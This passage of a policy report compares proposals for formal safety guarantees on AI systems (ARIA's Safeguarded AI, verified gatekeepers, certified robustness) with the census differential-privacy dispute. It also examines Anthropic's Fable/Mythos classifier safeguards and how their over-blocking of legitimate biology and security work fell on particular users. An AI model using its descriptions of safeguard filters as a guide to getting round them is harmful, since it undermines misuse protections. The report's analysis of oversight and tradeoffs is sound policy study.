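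Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting, and that it should overestimate the possible effects where it is uncertain. This answer is reasonable for equipment that engineers understand well. It is weaker when people react to what the system does, because a model that allows for every possible reaction may rule out every useful action. A self-driving car has the same problem if its model allows for the car in front stopping instantly.

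The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest test of these ideas that this report covers. An early version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts the program's budget at £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check it against a specification.

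The plan has since changed a great deal. ARIA (2025) explained in November 2025 that it had canceled a phase devoted to machine learning research because the program's director had concluded that ordinary AI progress would probably supply many of the abilities the phase was meant to develop. In the May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, the program's current director, Ammann, moves the £18 million set aside for that phase into tools for writing and checking proofs, and writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, worth £22 million in total, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

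With this change, ARIA partly concedes another objection, that companies racing to release AI systems won't wait for proofs about them. It aims to make proofs cheap enough to be worth using anyway, starting in areas where they already work. Ammann cites seL4, a small verified core for operating systems, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. That is good evidence that proofs work for well-defined software, but it doesn't show that engineers can specify what an AI system may do to society.

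Ammann accepts that specifications contain choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences, and wants the people affected to have a say in them. ARIA has funded six teams to study how to do this. Another open problem is that AI systems would help write the models and specifications as well as the proofs. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but it can't detect that a specification has left out the rural district. Ammann wants tools that would show people such gaps, and acknowledges that the value of AI's help depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

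### What is in use and what remains unmeasured

These guarantees are at very different stages:

| Guarantee | Status in December 2026 | Evidence on who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe following distance | Mobileye uses RSS in its driving systems | Studies of total traffic flow, not of particular groups |
| Certified robustness | Mostly research on standard sets of images | Accuracy by type of object, not by group of people |
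| AI-written software proofs | Complete for 123 libraries, within the limits above | No measurements of the costs to users or maintainers |
| Proofs about whole AI systems | Plans and funded research | None, because nobody has deployed such a system |

Researchers could fill some of these gaps with existing technology. A city could compare travel times and rear-end collisions on roads where self-driving cars keep different distances, and break down the results by type of road user. Developers could test certified classifiers on pictures of people and publish the accuracy for each group. There is nothing to measure yet for a power grid run by AI, but its designers could calculate how often each district would lose power under a proposed specification.

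## What the census record implies for introducing AI guarantees

People in the census dispute fought over how much protection was enough, who lost accuracy and who got to decide. Few claimed that the theorem behind differential privacy was wrong. Anyone who offers a guarantee about an AI system will face the same questions about protection, accuracy and authority. The census record supports seven pieces of advice, some more strongly than others, because nobody can rerun the 2020 census with a different process.

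### How much risk is acceptable

Officials should publicly decide how much risk is acceptable, separately from choosing a method. The Census Bureau instead set an accuracy target and searched for the smallest privacy-loss budget that met it, so the accuracy target determined how much risk people had to accept. In 2026 the Department of Commerce banned a method without stating how much risk the remaining methods could allow. The Data Foundation points out that giving up noise only shifts the tradeoff to coarser geography and withheld tables.

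For an AI system, a regulator might state the highest acceptable rate of some harm, and engineers would then compare ways of staying below it. But people rarely know how much protection they want until they see what they would have to give up for it, which depends on the method. Census users made many of their most specific demands only after demonstration data showed them what they stood to lose. The Data Foundation also concedes that the boundary between choosing how much protection to provide and choosing how to provide it is ambiguous. A regulator could set a provisional limit, ask engineers to estimate the tradeoffs of meeting it under several methods, and then publicly confirm or change it.

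At present, developers mostly set the limits for the most capable AI models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more capable in chemistry and biology than its predecessor but fell short of the next risk tier in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic kept the same safeguards. Anthropic had written the tiers and judged the test results, though outside researchers did some of the testing. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company is therefore revising its own restraints, though a developer may have good reasons to revise an early threshold.

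European law leaves developers much of the same freedom. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable, but it sets no numerical threshold. Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models define their own criteria for acceptable risk and have to justify them, and regulators can challenge those criteria.

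### What people lose, and what they were already losing

Anyone introducing a guarantee should also measure the old method's errors. The Census Bureau kept secret how much error its old method, swapping, had introduced, so many users compared the new noise with old figures they took to be exact. A hospital considering a diagnostic model with a formal guarantee should find out how often its doctors now make wrong diagnoses, and for which patients.

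Publishing an existing method's errors can backfire. Some census users took the Bureau's admissions about swapping for excuses, and a hospital that documents its doctors' mistakes may create evidence for a lawsuit. These risks are reasons to measure the errors early, before anyone is promoting a new method, but they are weak reasons not to measure them at all.

Developers also need to report the losses a new guarantee causes, broken down by group and in units people use, before anyone sets the parameters. The census record supports this advice most strongly. After outside analysts reported losses for particular reservations, towns and counties, the Bureau redesigned parts of the system and raised the privacy-loss budget. Nobody could have seen the need for those changes from epsilon alone. An AI developer could report, for example, how many more wrong answers per hundred a differentially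 private model gives about small towns than about large cities.

Early figures can do lasting damage. Many census users never looked past the first demonstration data. The list of groups also has no natural end, and estimates for the smallest groups will be poor. A developer could reduce the damage by publishing a range for each group and saying which settings might still change. Waiting for final figures would avoid false alarms, but then people could no longer influence the settings.

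### Agreeing on the tests first

The Bureau wrote its own acceptance test for its redistricting data, and the test left out areas with fewer than 500 people, which included most tribal areas. An Israeli project tried letting the people who wanted the data choose the tests. *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024) describes how Hod and Canetti helped Israel's Ministry of Health publish individual records of 2014 births with differential privacy instead of the older methods of protection it had planned to use.

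Hod and Canetti first proposed a fixed set of noisy tables, but the team at TIMNA, the ministry's health research platform, insisted on one row per birth. Hod and Canetti then proposed artificial records. The team initially rejected these too, because medical researchers distrusted them and the public might think the government was hiding something. The team accepted them only after Hod and Canetti added a test requiring nearly every artificial record to closely match a different real one.

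The project ended up with eight tests. The software chose settings at random from a list, generated a set of artificial records and scored them against the real ones, adding noise to the scores. It repeated this until one set passed every test. A mathematical result let it make as many attempts as it needed for twice the privacy cost of one. Each attempt used an epsilon of 4 to generate the records and 0.99 to score them, so the total was

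ε = 2 × (4 + 0.99) = 9.98.

The ministry published the scores with the data:

| Test | Limit | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in any count, as a share of all births | 1% | 0.44% |
| Largest ratio between true and published counts for any single category | 1.4 | 1.28 |
| Largest error in a group's average number of births per mother | 0.3 | about 0 |
| Largest error in a group's average birth weight | 100 grams | 29 grams |
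| Largest error in a group's average length of pregnancy | 1 week | 0.06 weeks |
| Largest error in the coefficients of a statistical model of birth weight | 30 | 27 |
| Average error in that model's predictions | 5 grams | 0.4 grams |
| Artificial records without a close match | 5% | 3.9% |

A doctor can judge whether an error of 29 grams matters without knowing what epsilon means. Hod and Canetti wanted to drop the second test because measuring it privately required so much noise, but the ministry's team said data users needed it, and the test stayed.

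The release went smoothly, but it was much easier than the census. It covered 165,915 births and six facts about each, compared with about 330 million people on millions of blocks. It included no geographic data, so no town's published population could shrink. It left out multiple births, and also the mother's population group, which was missing from too many records. It also gave the public new data, whereas the 2020 census took away exact counts.

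Tests agreed in good faith can also miss the loss of a whole group. One percent of 165,915 births is 1,659, so if 1,000 very young mothers had premature babies, the published data could lose all 1,000 and still pass the first test. The second test would catch the loss of all very young mothers or all very premature babies, but it doesn't check the combination. Five ministry officials and two researchers set the tests, and none of them was there to represent mothers.

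Not all of the requirements were set first, either. Late in the project, officials added a rule that no record in the published file could be unique, because they thought a private dataset ought to look private. The project also did not settle the acceptable risk separately. Hod and Canetti found that an epsilon of 1 gave poor data, so they looked for the smallest value that would pass the tests and capped it at 10, partly because other organizations had used similar values. The Bureau did something close to this. The Israeli release therefore supports the advice to agree on tests, but not the advice to settle risk first.

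The usual complaint about tests is that developers will aim at them and neglect everything else. Hod and Canetti deliberately designed their software to do this, so they published a list of intended uses and warned that other analyses might be wrong. An AI developer could publish a similar list and warning, though a chatbot has many more possible uses than a table of births.

### Outside checks and the power to say no

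The Bureau lost the full support of privacy experts by withholding the noisy measurements. For an AI guarantee, outsiders would need the specification, the assumptions, the proof and the test results for each group. Access to a version of the model without the guarantee would also help them measure any loss in performance that the guarantee causes.

Publishing some of this would also help attackers. Differential privacy is unusual because an agency can publish the whole method without weakening it. Someone seeking weapons advice from a chatbot would learn a lot from a detailed account of its filters. Hod and Canetti published their code and their errors but withheld the trained software that generated the records, to give attackers less to work with. Developers could show the most sensitive material only to approved auditors, but then everyone else would have to trust the auditors.

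Evidence is of limited use to people who can't act on it. The Bureau consulted the tribes, but it could refuse their requests and sometimes did. Judges in Alabama ruled that most of the claims in that lawsuit came too early, and judges in Florida ruled that the claims before them came too late. People affected by an AI guarantee need a forum that can delay it before it is deployed. Israel's officials had that power and used it to change the design.

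However, a forum like this may favor the people who know they are losing something. A planner can see that a town's count is wrong, but a woman whose neighbors could have worked out her race from the old tables does not know that the noise protected her, so she will not attend. If the Bureau had let its data users vote on epsilon, they might well have chosen no noise at all. The forum should therefore include someone whose job is to argue for the people the guarantee protects.

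### Guarantees that one office can cancel

Career executives chose the Bureau's privacy parameters, and five years later the Department of Commerce banned the whole method by internal order, without public comment. A developer could protect an AI guarantee from a similar reversal by writing it into a contract, a technical standard or a regulation that takes a public process to change.

The Bureau's history is a good argument against fixing too much. If Congress had written the first trial settings into law in 2019, tribes would have been left with very poor data. A statute may not help much either, since Title 13 still applies and the 2026 order nominally complies with it. The Data Foundation notes that Congress has also told the White House budget office to issue standards for rating each data product's sensitivity, with public risk assessments. As of July 2026, the office had not done so.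 It would be safer to fix the level of protection and the procedure for changing it, and to leave engineers free to improve the method.

### Would a better process have prevented the ban?

The Bureau did much of what this advice recommends. For years it held workshops, published code and trial data, and changed the settings when people complained, but it still lost the dispute over differential privacy. Perhaps the quality of the process hardly mattered, and the Bureau lost because a new administration wanted a different census.

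Politics explains the ban better. The order came five years after the redistricting data, well after the worst errors were gone. The Bureau reads it as also covering swapping, which data users had lived with for decades, so a department responding only to their complaints would have had no reason to ban it. The order was one of several changes the administration was pursuing. Hardy (2026) reports in *Counted* that by October the budget office was reviewing proposals to treat noncitizens as nonresidents, ask about citizenship and roll back the standards for collecting data on race and ethnicity. Clearer explanations of epsilon would not have stopped an administration with those plans.

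A better process might have given the method more defenders. Many privacy groups stayed silent during the earlier dispute, and demographers who might have resisted political interference had spent years attacking the Bureau's noise. Yet five professional organizations protested the order, and the department kept the order in place. These reforms therefore can't be counted on to make a guarantee politically safe. The case for them is that, in the years before the ban, better tests and earlier figures by group could have spared small communities a long fight over bad trial data and left them with more accurate counts.

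### Where AI differs from the census

Most AI developers are private companies, which have a reason to listen to their customers because customers can leave, as nobody could with the census. But some of the people affected by an AI system don't choose it, such as a hospital's patients or pedestrians near a self-driving car. Justin Phillips tried to get the Census Bureau's noisy measurements through the Freedom of Information Act, but outsiders can't use the Act to get a company's test results. Duties to publish and a forum with power are therefore more necessary for AI than for the census, but also harder to get.

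AI models also change much faster than the census. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, followed by 5.1 and then, in November, 5.2. A year of consultation about one version would end after customers had stopped using it. This is a reason to agree on tests, which a company can run on every version, rather than consult on each release. Faster change also makes mistakes less serious, because a company can repair a model within weeks, whereas states will use the 2020 counts until the next census.

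No single law makes AI developers keep a guarantee the way Title 13 makes the Bureau protect people's answers. A company that faces complaints about accuracy can drop the protection altogether, which is a reason to require it by contract or regulation. One advantage of having no such law is that a developer can often publish a model's exact errors, whereas Title 13 kept the Bureau from telling a town how much noise was in its count.

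Differential privacy's guarantee holds no matter what an attacker knows, but a proof that an AI system won't cause a blackout holds only if the model of the world it relies on is good enough. Engineers may not discover that the model is inadequate until a blackout happens. Outside checks therefore matter more for this kind of proof than for differential privacy, and they have to continue after deployment.

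Nobody has identified a person harmed by the 2010 census tables, while some AI failures could kill large numbers of people. This is the strongest reason to depart from the census advice. A developer who finds that a model can help make a biological weapon should not wait for a forum to discuss it before restricting the model, and may have to keep some details secret. A heavy loss of usefulness may also be worth accepting. But particular people still bear that loss, and it is no harder to measure when the danger is large.

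### Two versions of one model

Anthropic's current models are an example of this, though no theorem backs their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. When smaller AI systems called classifiers flag a question to Fable, a less capable Claude model usually answers it.

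Everyone benefits if the safeguards prevent an attack, but biologists and security workers face most of the disruption. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but thought misuse could be catastrophic and didn't want to delay the model by weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

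Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the cost at launch in one figure: the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Suppose 2 percent of sessions involved professional biology and the safeguards interrupted every one of them, along with 3 percent of the rest. The average would be

0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 3% = 4.9%.

The published figure would be true even though the model would be useless to biologists. Anthropic did not break the figure down by type of user.

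By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules for its biology classifier with advice from internal and external experts, and had cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. People asking about their lab results benefited most, but Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic acknowledged that a new cybersecurity classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Version 5.1 then reduced interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards by about 60 percent per coding session.

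Because Fable and Mythos are otherwise identical, anyone with access to both could measure exactly how much the safeguards lower performance. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports that Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent on a test of scientific research tasks. On designing proteins that bind to a target, where the safeguards should matter much more, the page reports 85.1 percent for Mythos and no score for Fable.

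The verification programs reduce the disruption for those who get in. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page invites teams whose legitimate work is affected to apply for adjusted safeguards. But Anthropic decides who qualifies. It developed its program for life scientists with the US government, and at launch it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations. A vaccine researcher in another country with the same need could not have qualified. Anthropic has been open about the tradeoff and quick to loosen restrictions that proved too broad. It could also publish how often the safeguards interrupt biologists, security workers and everyone else.

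### A hospital triage model

Suppose a hospital wants software to sort patients arriving at its emergency department. Of 50,000 patients a year, 5,000 need urgent care. The vendor uses conformal prediction to guarantee that the software will miss, on average, no more than 5 percent of urgent patients, or 250 a year, as long as future patients resemble past ones.

The EU's AI Act classes emergency triage as high-risk, but somebody would still have to decide whether 250 missed emergencies are acceptable. Before hearing from vendors, the hospital should ask a panel that includes patients, nurses, interpreters and doctors to set a provisional limit on missed emergencies. The panel also has to define an urgent case. If it counts only patients who need surgery or intensive care within a day, the guarantee won't cover someone in severe pain who needs neither.

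Next, the hospital reviews last year's records to see how its nurses did. It then runs the model silently for three months, while nurses go on making the decisions, and has doctors check both afterward. Converted to a full year, the hypothetical results are:

| Urgent patients | Missed by nurses | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 who need an interpreter | 60 (12%) | 115 (23%) |
| 4,500 others | 290 (6%) | 135 (3%) |
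| All 5,000 | 350 (7%) | 250 (5%) |

The model meets its guarantee and prevents 100 missed emergencies a year. It also nearly doubles missed emergencies among patients who need an interpreter, which the vendor's 5 percent figure doesn't show. A three-month trial would include about 125 urgent patients from this group. The model would miss about 6 of them at a 5 percent miss rate and about 29 at 23 percent, so the trial is long enough to reveal the problem. It is too short to reliably tell 5 percent from 8 percent, since 8 percent would mean only 10 misses.

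The hospital publishes the table, and an independent statistician checks it against the patient records. The panel can refuse to let the model go live. The contract requires the vendor to repeat the silent trial for every major new version and to get the panel's approval before changing a threshold, and no manager can waive these terms alone.

The vendor offers to set a separate threshold for patients who need an interpreter, which would reduce missed cases among them to about 25 a year. The model would then flag more non-urgent patients in the group. If the group includes 4,500 non-urgent patients and the share flagged rises from 20 to 45 percent, staff would have to see about 1,125 more people quickly each year, or about three a day, and others would wait longer.

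If the department can't manage three more a day, the panel could instead have nurses continue to sort the patients who need an interpreter and let the model sort everyone else. The hospital would then miss about 195 emergencies a year, fewer than with the nurses alone or with the vendor's original model, and no group would be worse off than before.
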